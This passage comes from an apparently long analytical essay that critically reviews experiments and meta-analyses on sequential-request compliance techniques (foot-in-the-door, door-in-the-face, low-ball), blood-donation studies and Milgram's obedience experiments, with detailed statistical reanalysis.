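In the original experiment, 8 of the 36 people in the group with no first call agreed, so at least 16 of 36 had to agree in the other group before a standard test would treat chance as an unlikely explanation. An experiment of that size can therefore produce a clear positive result only when compliance at least doubles. If the true effect is modest, the experiments that succeed will be those that overestimated it by chance, and those are the ones that become famous. Later and larger studies will then tend to find a smaller effect, even though nobody did anything wrong.

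The same arithmetic makes the failures hard to interpret. If a small request multiplies compliance by 1.47, raising it from 22% to about 33%, an experiment with 36 people per group would detect the effect only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 280 people per group. A nonsignificant result is strong evidence against the effect in a study of that size, but almost no evidence in one as small as the original. If the Polish and Ukrainian samples were nearer 36 than 280, one success in four attempts is about what a weak but real effect would produce.

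The technique could have had nearly the same effect in Ukraine and Poland even though only the Ukrainian result was significant, with one just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. Showing that it worked better in Ukraine would take a direct comparison of the two effects, which usually needs even larger samples than detecting either one.

The fall in compliance between 2003 and 2013 is more informative. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute their results to the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning that it closely resembles everyday life. Presumably they mean that people respond to such calls as they would to any call from a stranger, so the results change when ordinary dealings with strangers change. Macmillan Learning makes a similar point more bluntly, asking what woman today would let five or six unknown men into her home for two hours because of a telephone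 call, and suggests that conceptual replications may now teach more.

The 2013 result does not necessarily refute the 1966 finding, because the same words may have meant something different to the people hearing them. A request that was tedious in Palo Alto may have sounded dangerous fifty years later, so the replication may have tested a riskier act than the original did. If so, the later failures are weak evidence that a small first request makes people more likely to agree to a nuisance, but not to something that looks risky. But the declining use of the telephone for surveys or a growing suspicion of charities and consumer groups would explain the drop in compliance just as well.

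A general loss of interest in strangers' requests cannot be the whole explanation, because *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, the direct replication of door-in-the-face by Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, found compliance rates close to those of 45 years earlier. No newer direct replication of the household-products calls seems to have appeared, and one of the lawn-sign experiment is also hard to find. Repeating the calls now would require a large sample. If 5% of people would still accept the home visit when asked outright, an 80% chance of detecting a rate ratio of 1.47 would require about 1,600 people in each group.

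## Pooled results: size, duration and reversals

A weak effect is hard to detect in groups of 36 people, so psychologists have combined the experiments. Guéguen's *Compliance and the Four Walls Technique* lists five meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door: Beaman and colleagues (1983); Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984); Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986); Burger (1999); and Pascual and Guéguen (2005). In the first four, the effect size r was between about .09 and .17, and the researchers agree that the effect is small and often absent. If about a third of people comply overall, those values mean between nine and sixteen more people complying in every hundred.

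The .17 is Dillard and colleagues' estimate of the effect under the best conditions they could identify, so the typical effect is smaller. The agreement between the reviews is also weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because three of the teams worked within three years of one another and must have pooled many of the same experiments.

### What 1.47 means

In Burger's raw count, 41.5% of the 4,264 people who had carried out a small first request complied with the larger one, compared with 28.3% of the 4,092 who received only the larger one. The ratio of these percentages is 1.47, the figure used in the earlier arithmetic about longer sequences. The same counts give an r of about .14.

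Burger labels the 1.47 an odds ratio, but it is a rate ratio, 41.5% divided by 28.3%. Odds divide the share who comply by the share who don't, which gives 0.71 (41.5/58.5) and 0.39 (28.3/71.7), and an odds ratio of 1.80.

The choice between a rate ratio and an odds ratio matters when estimating the effect on much rarer acts. In the earlier example of a crime that 1 person in 1,000 would commit if asked outright, four favours raised the share to 4.7 in 1,000, assuming a constant rate ratio. A constant odds ratio of 1.80 would raise it to about 10 in 1,000, so about 99% of people would still refuse. Nobody has tested whether either ratio stays constant for rare acts.

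Burger's pooling method is also open to question, because it adds up raw counts from all the experiments as if they were one large study. This can create a difference where there is none. Suppose one study asks people to answer a short survey, and 60% agree with or without an earlier request. Another asks for a day's work, and 10% agree either way. If the survey study has 300 people in its small-request group and 100 in its control group, and the other study has the reverse, the pooled rates are 47.5% after a small request and 22.5% without, even though neither study found an effect. Burger's small-request and control groups are nearly equal in total size, which makes a distortion this severe unlikely, but the groups could still be unequal within individual studies.

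His other limitation is that he used only published papers in English. Journals have tended to prefer experiments that worked, so he probably missed some that failed. If unpublished experiments that showed no effect had as many participants in total as the experiments he pooled, the gap of 13 percentage points would shrink to about 7, and the rate ratio to 1.23. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many such experiments there were.

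Pascual and Guéguen's 2005 review seems to be the most recent meta-analysis of foot-in-the-door, and no meta-analysis seems to correct for unpublished studies that found no effect. The best available estimate is therefore more than twenty years old and more likely to be too high than too low.

### How long the effect lasts

Someone who spaces out his requests needs the effect of each favour to last until the next one. The reviewers found no relation between the length of the delay and the size of the effect, but the longest delays in the experiments were two to three weeks. The experiments therefore don't show whether the effect would last if Ruth's stranger waited four months between favours.

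Even within those few weeks, the reviewers could easily have missed a halving of the effect. If it fell from 13 points to between 6 and 7 over a fortnight, an experiment with four groups (small request or none, short delay or long) would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is some 6,300 people in total, three quarters of the number in Burger's whole pool.

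Delay also has a different meaning depending on who makes the second request, and an average over all the experiments hides this.

### When a first request backfires

Chartrand and colleagues varied both the delay before the larger request and who made it. In their control group, 27% agreed to the larger request. When the same person made both requests, only 7% agreed if the larger one came immediately, but 62.5% agreed if it came two days later. When a different person made the larger request, at least half agreed with or without the delay.

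So delay made a very large difference when the same person made both requests, and a much smaller one when a different person made the second. A review that averages across both kinds of experiment could find no relation between delay and the size of the effect, even though the technique needs a delay to work when one person makes both requests.

These percentages fit groups of only 15 or 16 people, with 4 agreeing in the control group, 1 after the immediate second request and 10 after two days. If these counts are right, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between 4 and 1 about one time in three, so the evidence for a reversal is weak. The gap between asking at once and waiting two days is much harder to explain by chance.

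Chartrand and colleagues made the larger request to people who had agreed to the small one. If the percentages leave out people who refused the small request, screening may explain part of the lead over the control group. It cannot explain the difference between 7% and 62.5%, because both groups were screened by the same small request.

As with the 7% result, a small request reduced agreement to a larger one in other experiments. Burger describes one with university professors, in which 33% agreed to the larger request after a small one and 57% agreed without it. In another, on collecting for a cancer charity, 3% agreed after a small request and 26% without it. Someone who knew only about the Palo Alto lawn signs would have expected the small request to help in both.

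Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983), in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*, started from the same mixed record of experiments, in which a sequence of requests could raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged. They argued that the outcome depends on what information people have available when they decide, and four experiments supported their predictions. This idea is compatible with Burger's account in terms of several processes. It also fits the case where the same person asks again immediately, when the most available fact about him is that he has just received a favour.

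If one badly timed step in a long sequence can cut compliance to a quarter of what a direct request would achieve, as in the 7% group, that reversal cancels the gains from more than three good steps at 1.47 each. Ruth's stranger can avoid the worst of this by waiting, or by having the next request come from someone else, which is easy for anyone who runs several accounts.

### Paying for the first favour, and asking for a good cause

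Dillard and colleagues found that the success of foot-in-the-door depended on whether an incentive came with the first request. Burger and Caldwell saw such an effect in a single experiment, where paying some petition signers $1 made them less likely to agree later to help with a food drive. The effort involved in the first request did not have the effect that self-perception theory predicts. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the theory has serious flaws, although it does predict their result about incentives.

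Paying for the first favour matters less if the requester plans to keep paying. The finding concerns people who are paid for a first favour and then asked to do a larger one for free, usually for charity. It does not show that someone who earned $20 for a small errand would be reluctant to accept $200 for a bigger one.

Dillard and colleagues also found that neither foot-in-the-door nor door-in-the-face works without a prosocial topic, meaning a cause that benefits others, such as road safety or a charity. Reingen and Kernan (1979), in *More Evidence on Interpersonal Yielding*, had tested both techniques in a field experiment with a commercial request for information. Foot-in-the-door did better than door-in-the-face, but the share of people who actually complied did not differ significantly from that in the control groups.

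If the condition is strict, it is a serious obstacle to the strong version of the claim, since few people would regard an illegal shipment of chemicals as a good cause. But it may not be strict. Researchers have tested so few requests outside charity and public service that a missing effect could reflect a shortage of experiments. As late as 2008, Guéguen, Marchand and colleagues noted in *Foot-in-the-Door Technique Using a Courtship Request* that researchers had generally used prosocial requests. In their experiment, a young man invited women in the street for a drink, after asking some of them for directions.

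We can learn little from the pooled experiments about favours to acquaintances, like Ruth's, which are neither charity nor commerce. Requesters can also lie about the cause. A recruiter who says that the parcel contains medicine for a sick relative gives his request a prosocial topic, and what matters then is how long Ruth keeps believing him.

### Door-in-the-face

In the study that introduced door-in-the-face, Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to accompany a group of boys from a juvenile detention centre on a two-hour trip to the zoo. They first asked some of the students to volunteer at the centre for two hours a week for two years. Students who refused agreed to the zoo trip three times as often as students who were asked only about the zoo. Genschow and colleagues successfully repeated this experiment.

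The technique has one methodological advantage over foot-in-the-door. Almost everybody refuses the opening request, as with Snyder and Cunningham's fifty questions, so screening cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Door-in-the-face works under nearly the opposite conditions from foot-in-the-door. Dillard and colleagues estimated its r at .15 at most and found that it worked only when the second request followed quickly. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, conclude from the meta-analyses that the same person must make both requests, face to face, for the same beneficiary and a prosocial purpose. Having a different person make the second request protects the foot-in-the-door effect but would eliminate this one.

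Cialdini and colleagues explained the effect by reciprocal concessions, in which the requester gives way and the other person feels obliged to do the same. But Fern, Monroe and Avila found that a bigger concession did not produce a bigger effect. Other researchers have proposed that people comply because they feel guilty about refusing or want to repair the impression they have made.

Terrier and colleagues tested this in the corridors of a French university. An experimenter asked 126 female students to help a food charity every weekend for at least a year. All of them refused, and the experimenter then asked them to help for a single Saturday. Another 42 students heard only the Saturday request.

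| What the experimenter added to the large request | Agreed to one Saturday |
|---|---|
| No large request | 12 of 42 (28.6%) |
| Nothing | 22 of 42 (52.4%) |
| That he understood why some people could not accept | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
| That he found it hard to understand why some people could not | 31 of 42 (73.8%) |

One sentence of sympathy removed the effect, and one sentence of reproach strengthened it. This fits guilt or a wish to look better to the experimenter, but not reactance, which should have made the reproached students more stubborn. The strengthening is less certain than the removal, because the gap between 31 and 22 is only just statistically significant. The result concerns verbal compliance, since the experimenter took a name and telephone number from those who agreed and nobody reports how many came on the Saturday.

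Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, pooled results for verbal and behavioural compliance separately. The effect on verbal compliance was r = .126 across 78 comparisons. The effect on behavioural compliance was r = .052 across 39 comparisons and was not statistically significant. The University at Buffalo, where the three worked, announced that the technique might get people to agree to a donation but did not get them to follow through.

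The drop from .126 to .052 is weaker support for that reading than it seems, because r shrinks when an act becomes rarer. If 40% of people agree after door-in-the-face and 28% agree without it, r is .13. If half of those who agreed in each group then turn up, the rates are 20% and 14%, and r falls to .08. If only a quarter turn up, the rates are 10% and 7%, and r is .05. In each case the technique still brings in 43% more helpers, and the people it persuaded turn up as often as the others who agreed. The 2012 figures could therefore reflect empty promises made under pressure, or just how often people who agree to help fail to turn up.

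*50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) adds more recent experiments. It gives an r of .14 for verbal compliance (89 comparisons) and .08 for behavioural compliance (53 comparisons), both statistically significant. Only the behavioural effects have grown over time. They are also larger for requests for money than for volunteering, perhaps because people can donate on the spot but have to remember to turn up later to volunteer.

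The technique suits a requester with a criminal purpose poorly, because he has to open with something even worse than what he wants. The stranger would ask Ruth for a year of customer files and twenty unlicensed orders in the hope that she would settle for one, and that first request would reveal everything he was trying to hide. Guilt would not help him much either, since few people feel bad about refusing to commit a crime.

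### Low-ball

The low-ball technique, in which the requester gets agreement and then raises the cost, has the largest pooled effect of the three. Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, collected 19 published comparisons, most of them from field settings. In total, 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those told the full cost at the outset. This gives an r of .21 and, in this case, a true odds ratio of 2.41.

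Burger and Caputo's printed totals are slightly off. The 19 studies in their list add up to 934 and 855 people, 20 more in each group than the totals they used. Correcting this gives rates of 52.6% and 31.8% and an odds ratio of 2.38, which doesn't change the result in any important way. Burger and Caputo also added raw counts together, but this made little difference. The average of the 19 separate gaps, calculated from the published figures for each study, is 22 percentage points, and the gap between the pooled rates is 21.

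Joule's 1987 study of tobacco deprivation is an outlier, with 48 of 64 people complying after a low-ball compared with 1 of 24 without it. Leaving that study out lowers the overall gap to 18 points, still larger than any gap in the reviews of foot-in-the-door.

Whether the technique works seems to depend on how much larger the second request is. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people for a total of $2 for the American Cancer Society. They asked the control group for the full sum at once, and 26.3% gave it. The others first agreed to give a smaller sum and were then asked for the rest.

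| First request | Final total | Gave $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2 | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | $2 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | $2 | 10.8% |

Each of these groups had 37 people, too few to show that any one of them differed from the control group. The decline from the top row to the bottom is much clearer. Burger and Caputo then looked at all five comparisons, from three papers, in which the requester had raised a measurable cost by at least half. The low-ball groups complied less often than the controls (27.6% against 35.5%), but this difference could be chance. (Burger and Caputo give an odds ratio of 1.29, which is again a rate ratio; the odds ratio is 1.45.) These five comparisons included all four in which the technique failed to raise compliance.

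Burger and Caputo suggest that a steep rise provokes reactance or takes the request outside the range that people regard as reasonable. Either would make it harder to turn a harmless promise into a serious offence. But there are only five comparisons, and they cover only increases that researchers can count, such as dollars or survey questions. The increase from sending an order to sending one without a licence can't be expressed as a percentage.

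The low-ball also commits people to a particular requester. In two experiments by Burger and Petty (1981), the effect shrank or vanished when a different person announced the higher cost. In Burger and Cornelius (2003), people whom the requester interrupted before they could say yes later accepted the higher cost less often than people who had agreed aloud. If Ruth has told the stranger that she will send the order, she has to go back on her word to him if she wants to back out when the problem with the licence comes up.

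Two of the newest low-ball experiments suggest that the technique can work even when the request isn't for a charity. Guéguen and Pascual (2014) used a request that they describe in their title as "a deviant one". In the first experiment, 80% agreed after a low-ball, compared with 38% in the control group, and in the second the rates were 45% and 27.5%. Burger and Caputo don't explain what the request was, so it is hard to place on the compliance tiers.

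### Compared with a single sentence

Request sequences take time and need several contacts. For comparison, two techniques that need only one contact have their own meta-analyses. In the "but you are free" technique, the requester adds that the other person is free to accept or refuse. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, a pre-registered meta-analysis (one with methods fixed in advance), pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an effect of g = 0.44, or an r of about .21. In the pique technique, the requester asks for an odd amount, such as 37 cents, so that people think about the request instead of refusing from habit. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* reports an r of .27 across 17 comparisons.

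| Technique | Source | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Dillard and colleagues | .17 at best |
| Foot-in-the-door | Burger | .14 (calculated from his counts) |
| Door-in-the-face | Feeley and colleagues | .13 verbal, .05 behavioural |
| Door-in-the-face | *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* | .14 verbal, .08 behavioural |
| Low-ball | Burger and Caputo | .21 |
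| "But you are free" | *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* | .21 (converted from g) |
| Pique | *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* | .27 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Experimenters using the single-sentence techniques typically ask passers-by for small change, while those using foot-in-the-door have asked people to put up lawn signs or allow home visits. Publication bias may also have inflated some rows more than others. Even so, it is striking that telling people they may refuse appears to raise compliance more than asking them for a smaller favour first.

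The reassurance doesn't help everywhere. French students who were told that a refusal was understandable agreed to the Saturday request no more often than the control group. They heard this with a first request that everybody was going to refuse, and it removed the guilt that the second request relied on. When there is no earlier refusal to feel guilty about, the reassurance mainly removes pressure. A requester who wanted as many small donations as possible would do well to give it and skip the first favour.

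## Costly requests and longer sequences

Most of the experiments behind these averages asked for something that many people would have done anyway. *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (Foss and Dempsey, 1979) pointed out that between 17% and 50% of people in the control groups of the early studies agreed to the target request without any earlier favour. Few of those requests can have been very unpleasant, so the averages give little idea of how well a first favour works when most people are reluctant to do what is asked.

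Blood donation is a better test. It takes about an hour, which puts it in tier 2 for time, but many people who have never given blood are afraid to, and in that respect it is closer to tier 3 than a lawn sign is. Researchers can also check whether people who promised to donate showed up, because the blood service has a list of who came.

### Giving blood

Cialdini and Ascani made the first attempt in 1976, with a request to give blood. Among people who first received a small request, 3% gave blood, compared with 11% of those asked only to give blood. If each group had about sixty people, two gave blood in the first group and seven in the second, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. The result doesn't support the technique, but it isn't evidence that the first request put people off either.

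Cialdini and Ascani had asked for blood straight after the first favour. Foss and Dempsey wondered whether that left people too little time to start seeing themselves as helpful, so their first experiment varied the delay. Two women presenting themselves as Red Cross volunteers went round the dormitories of a small rural university and asked residents to put a poster on their doors advertising an upcoming bloodmobile visit. The request for a pint of blood came immediately, three days later or five days later. A control group was asked only for blood.

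The second experiment was conducted by telephone at a large urban university. It tested whether accepting a Red Cross poster was too small a favour, or the Red Cross too obviously a good cause, for the act to teach people anything about themselves. Callers asked some students to answer five questions about blood donation, others to accept the poster, and others to recruit four friends as donors. Three to five days later, a different caller asked for blood donations. The third experiment made much the same three requests in person, on the campus used in the first experiment.

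| Experiment | Promised to give: first request | Promised to give: control | Came to give: first request | Came to give: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 13 of 57 (23%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| 2 | 21 of 80 (26%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 3 of 105 (3%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| 3 | 38 of 95 (40%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 19 of 127 (15%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

(The groups are larger in the right-hand half because the researchers could look up everyone on the donor list, including people they had failed to reach a second time.)

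In the first experiment, about half of those who promised to give blood came. In the second, 27 people promised and at most three came, so counting promises would have overestimated the number of donors at least ninefold.

The third experiment is the only one in which the first request seems to have worked, and nearly all of the effect comes from the poster group, where 10 of 43 gave blood. Foss and Dempsey attribute this to an accident of sampling, because 47% of that group had given blood before, compared with 37% of the control group, and previous donors are much more willing to give again. But that difference is too small to explain the result. Across the experiment, 24% of previous donors and 8% of the others gave, and at those rates the poster group should have beaten the control group by less than two percentage points. The actual gap was 18 points, partly because only two people in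 the control group gave, when about five should have. Chance is a better explanation, since Foss and Dempsey compared nine groups with controls on two measures each, and eighteen comparisons will produce about one false positive on average at the usual threshold.

They concluded that foot-in-the-door "does not work with blood donation", but the counts are too small to support such a definite claim. Comparing each group only with the control group from its own experiment avoids the distortion possible in Burger's pooling. Combining the three experiments this way gives a rate ratio of about 1.3, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.65 to 2.7. Adding Cialdini and Ascani's result, again assuming groups of about sixty, lowers the ratio to roughly 0.95, with a range from 0.5 to 1.8. That range includes a halving of the donation rate, no effect, and the 1.47 of the pooled experiments.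 The four experiments together had 52 donors, 15 of them in control groups.

Foss and Dempsey knew that their samples were small, but defended them on practical grounds. If 12% of people give blood when asked directly, a technique that improved on this by a quarter would bring in three more donors per hundred, and the blood service would have to contact everybody twice to get them. They thought the extra work would hardly be worth it. That is right when volunteers have to make the calls, but not when a second contact takes the requester no extra effort or money.

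The experiments also contain an accidental test of self-perception. Foss and Dempsey failed to reach 64 people for the second request after they had received the first. If doing a favour leads people to see themselves as helpers, some of the 64 should have given blood without being asked again, at least on the rural campus, where almost everyone knew when the bloodmobile was coming. Only one did. The comparison with the other groups is rough, because people who are hard to reach may be busier than the rest, but there is little sign that the first favour alone led people to donate.

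### Who gives anyway

Having donated before predicted donation far better than the first request did. In the first experiment, 14 of the 17 previous donors in the follow-up turned up, compared with 4 of the 19 people who had never given. In the third experiment, previous donors were three times as likely as other people to give.

This gives a blood service a reason to screen. Asking "Have you given before?" takes a few seconds, and the difference in donation between people who had given and people who hadn't was larger than the effect of any favour in these experiments. But the strong version of the claim is about people who would not otherwise act, which here means those who had never given, and the first experiment has almost no information about them. Among the people in the follow-up who had never given, 4 of 16 came after a first request and none of 3 came in the control group. Ruth,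 who has never released an unlicensed order, is like a first-time donor. A stranger would find it much easier to persuade a dispatcher who had done it before.

Other researchers have had better results with blood donation. *The efficacy of interactive communication interventions for motivating blood donation*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Hayes and colleagues (1984) in which foot-in-the-door increased donations among current donors, lapsed donors and people who had never given. Door-in-the-face led to fewer donations than a direct request. The increase among people who had never given is the only sign in this literature that a first request can bring in reluctant people. However, *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a study of whether wearing a ribbon for blood donation makes people more willing to volunteer, notes that the expected effect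 of a first act has not replicated consistently, and lists blood donation among the fields where it has failed. The study uses "slacktivism" for the opposite effect, in which people wear the ribbon instead of doing the larger act.

Asking people to confirm that they will act can narrow the gap between promise and deed without a sequence of growing requests. Lipsitz, Kallmeyer and colleagues (1989), in *Counting on Blood Donors*, varied the reminder call that students received before a blood drive. Some students were only reminded of the place and time and the need to eat beforehand. Others also agreed that the organisers could count on them, and significantly more of this group came. Reminder calls go to people who have already been approached about giving, so the study shows how to hold people to a decision, which is easier than getting a reluctant person to make one.

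### Small gifts, organs and cigarettes

The technique can increase giving to charity when the gift requested is inexpensive. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Paradigm*, Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983) had residents in Israel sign a petition supporting a centre for the handicapped. When a collector visited about two weeks later, 92% gave money, compared with 53% of neighbours who had received no earlier request. If the 92% covers only those who signed, part of the gap might exist because people willing to sign were already more willing to give. That could explain the whole gap only if at least two fifths of the residents had refused to sign, which is hard to believe of such a petition.

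This is real behaviour, since people gave money. But a request that more than half of people grant without an earlier request must be small. The amounts are clearer in Pliner, Hart and colleagues (1974), who nearly doubled the number of contributors to a cancer fund in a Toronto suburb. Without an earlier request, 48% of residents gave, and Foss and Dempsey report that the average gift was under a dollar. Both studies belong in tier 1, or at the bottom of tier 2.

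Online, the first request can be even smaller. *To Ask or Not to Ask* reports three experiments with 1,287 people, in which a charity either asked for a donation immediately or first asked people for their opinions of its campaign. Those who had given an opinion engaged more with the charity and were, for instance, more willing to read about it. Fundraisers would welcome this, but reading takes only a minute.

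Organ donation seems a natural test at tier 3. *An Application of the Foot-in-the-Door Technique to Organ Donation* (Carducci, Deuser and colleagues, 1989) measured how willing people said they were to become donors, but telling a researcher this takes a second and isn't binding. Joining a donor register has legal weight in many countries, and researchers could check whether people had joined, though experiments on request sequences seem not to have done so. Even registering requires nothing more of donors during their lifetime, apart from the discomfort of thinking about it. Giving a kidney while alive is a large personal sacrifice, but nobody has tested a request sequence on it. If stated willingness shrinks as promises to give blood did, a gain on a questionnaire could easily fail to appear in registrations.

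Joule (1987), in *Tabacco deprivation*, asked smokers to go without cigarettes for 18 hours and compared foot-in-the-door with a low-ball in which people went through intermediate acts on the way to the full request. The low-ball did much better, which made this study the outlier in Burger and Caputo's list. Only 4% of the control group complied, as low as the donation rate at the urban university, so people can sometimes be led to accept a request that almost everyone would otherwise refuse.

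Joule's result also casts some doubt on the idea that a low-ball fails when the request becomes much more demanding, because giving up cigarettes for most of a day is hard for a smoker. Two things may have made it easier. A low-ball gets people to make a promise, whereas answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to giving blood. Many smokers would also like to smoke less, so a request to abstain fits their intentions even though it goes against their craving. Few of the strong version's examples ask for something people already want to do.

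### A second foot in the door

All of these sequences had a single step before the target request, except perhaps Joule's low-ball. The common picture of a gradual slide requires more steps, but experiments with three or more requests are scarce. In *Compliance Employing a Two-Feet-in-the-Door Procedure*, Goldman, Creason and McCall (1981) put a moderate request between the small and large ones and reported that two steps worked better than one.

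Foss and Dempsey cite some support for this idea from Seligman, Bush and Kirsch (1976), who found in telephone interviews that a larger target request needed a larger first request. If that holds generally, a requester faces a trade-off, because a larger first request prepares people better for a large target, but fewer people grant it, so fewer hear the target. A moderate request in between might avoid this trade-off. The small favour would prepare people for the moderate one, which would be large enough to prepare them for the target.

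The blood experiments offer no support for the second point. Recruiting four friends is a much larger favour than taking a poster, yet no student refused on the telephone, so the expected trade-off did not arise. But in the second and third experiments, only 3 of the 75 people asked to recruit friends gave blood, compared with 3 of 66 in the control groups. Agreeing may have been too easy, since nobody checked whether the students spoke to their friends.

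Psychologists have since tried a double sequence on student smokers, asking them to stop smoking for 24 hours. One group heard only that request, two groups heard one small request first, and a fourth heard two small requests first. Both the single and double sequences made students more likely to say they would stop, but only the double sequence significantly increased the number who went 24 hours without smoking.

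This is the best evidence that a further step can turn a promise into an act, but it is easy to overinterpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6 of 60 students abstain in the control group, 13 of 60 after one request and 15 of 60 after two. A standard test would find a significant difference between 15 and 6 but not between 13 and 6, although only two more students abstain after two requests than after one. As with the Polish and Ukrainian results, only a direct comparison of the two sequences could show a real difference between them.

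Besides hearing an extra request, students in a double sequence have more contact with the researchers, spend more time thinking about the subject and, in most designs, agree to something larger than students who hear only one small request. A clean test would compare four groups, which would hear the small request, the moderate one, both or neither before the costly request. If the group that heard both agreed to the costly request no more often than the group that heard only the moderate one, the requester could skip the small one.

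Three requests, counting the target, is a short sequence. Psychologists seem to have run no controlled test with the five or six favours over several months that Ruth's stranger would need. The obedience experiments used a longer series of graded shocks, but the steps were minutes apart and supervised by an authority.

### Cost against compliance

The next table shows the blood and charity results beside those of the two Palo Alto experiments. The blood rows for Foss and Dempsey add up all three of their experiments.

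| Target request | Cost to the person | After a first request | Without one | Did researchers see it carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a cancer fund (Pliner and colleagues) | Under $1 on average | Nearly double | 48% | Yes |
| Gift for the handicapped (Schwarzwald and colleagues) | A gift at the door | 92% | 53% | Yes |
| Household inventory (Freedman and Fraser) | Two hours and some privacy | 53% | 22% | No |
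| Large lawn sign (Freedman and Fraser) | An ugly yard for a week or more | 47–76% | 17% | No |
| Promise to give blood (Foss and Dempsey) | None yet | 38% | 32% | No |
| Giving blood (Foss and Dempsey) | An hour, a needle and some fear | 12% | 9% | Yes |
| Giving blood (Cialdini and Ascani) | The same | 3% | 11% | Yes |

The first request clearly changed what people did only where the act was easy. The large gains in the middle rows are in how many people said yes. Where researchers asked for something unpleasant and then checked whether people did it, the gain is small or absent. This fits the view that a small favour can sway people who are already close to agreeing, and that such people are common where half the neighbourhood would give anyway and rare where hardly anyone would.

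The delay between promise and act changes down the table along with the burden of the act, so delay may explain some of the difference. The same may be true of door-in-the-face, where requests for money produced more action than requests for volunteers. The table includes neither an easy act with a day's delay nor an unpleasant one that people could perform on the spot, and either would separate the effect of delay from that of burden.

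Low base rates could hide a real effect. If 12% of people give blood when asked directly, and a first request multiplies that by 1.47, an experiment needs about 620 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 3% give, as at the urban university, it needs about 2,800 per group. Foss and Dempsey's largest experiment had 163 people in total, so we would expect them to find no effect whether or not the technique has its usual modest effect on blood donation.

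The same counts do rule out an effect as large as that of the lawn signs. The small safe-driving sign multiplied agreement to the large one by 4.6, while the blood experiments are consistent with a factor of at most 2.7, or 1.8 once Cialdini and Ascani's donors are included. An effect as large as the sign's would have shown up even in groups of thirty or forty students.

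## Harming and cheating by degrees

Giving blood is unpleasant, but few people think it wrong. The closest controlled studies of acts that most people do think wrong either lead participants to believe they are hurting a stranger on a scientist's instructions or give them chances to cheat for small sums of money. Both kinds of study usually proceed by small steps, and a few researchers have compared those steps with a single large demand.

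### Thirty switches

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. For the first one he published (Milgram, 1963), he recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he called a study of memory and paid them $4.50 for turning up. Each man met an amiable accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner".

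The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. He then seated the teacher at a shock generator and gave him a 45-volt shock as a sample. The generator had 30 switches in labelled groups, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. *Basic Instructions for Participants*, a questionnaire that asks people where they would have stopped, reproduces the scale. The labels start at "Slight Shock", with the tenth switch (150 volts) under "Strong Shock" and the twentieth (300 volts) under "Intense Shock". The last two switches were marked only XXX.

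The teacher read out word pairs, then tested the learner on them, pressing the next switch up for every wrong answer. The learner's answers followed a script. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four prods in a fixed order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

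Of the 40 men, 26 pressed the last switch. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five stopped after 300 volts, four after 315, two after 330, and one each after 345, 360 and 375.

That 65% is among the higher results. Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, changing who was in the room, who gave the orders and how close the learner sat. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obedience meant giving the maximum shock. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% gave it.

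These figures differ greatly from those for ordinary request sequences. If 70% of people agreed at each of thirty steps, about 1 person in 44,000 would finish. For 65% to finish, an average of 98.6% must agree at each step. Either the teachers were not making thirty separate decisions, or something made each new one very easy.

### No natural place to stop

Gilbert (1981), in *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies*, argued that the small increments explained much of the obedience. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, describe this as a "multiple foot-in-the-door". A person who has given a 15-volt shock will give a 30-volt one because it hardly differs from the last, and the same is true at every later switch.

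The argument contains two ideas. One is ordinary foot-in-the-door, in which each press changes the teacher and makes him readier for the next. The other is that a graded series never gives him a good reason to stop, because a man who refuses to give 165 volts has to explain, at least to himself, why 150 was acceptable. This second idea doesn't require any change in the teacher, and the difficulty of justifying a stop should disappear as soon as something other than the voltage changes.

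The men's stopping points fit the second idea better. For the first nineteen switches, nothing changed but the voltage, and nobody stopped. Then the learner pounded on the wall, and nine of the fourteen men who refused did so within two switches.

Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found a similar pattern in eight versions of the experiment in which the learner protested earlier and first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Disobedience was most likely at that switch in every version. More people stopped at 150 volts in the versions with lower overall obedience, whereas the number stopping at any other switch did not vary with overall obedience. The learner's cries of pain, which grew louder with the voltage, were not associated with stopping. Packer interpreted the refusals as recognition of the learner's right to end the experiment.

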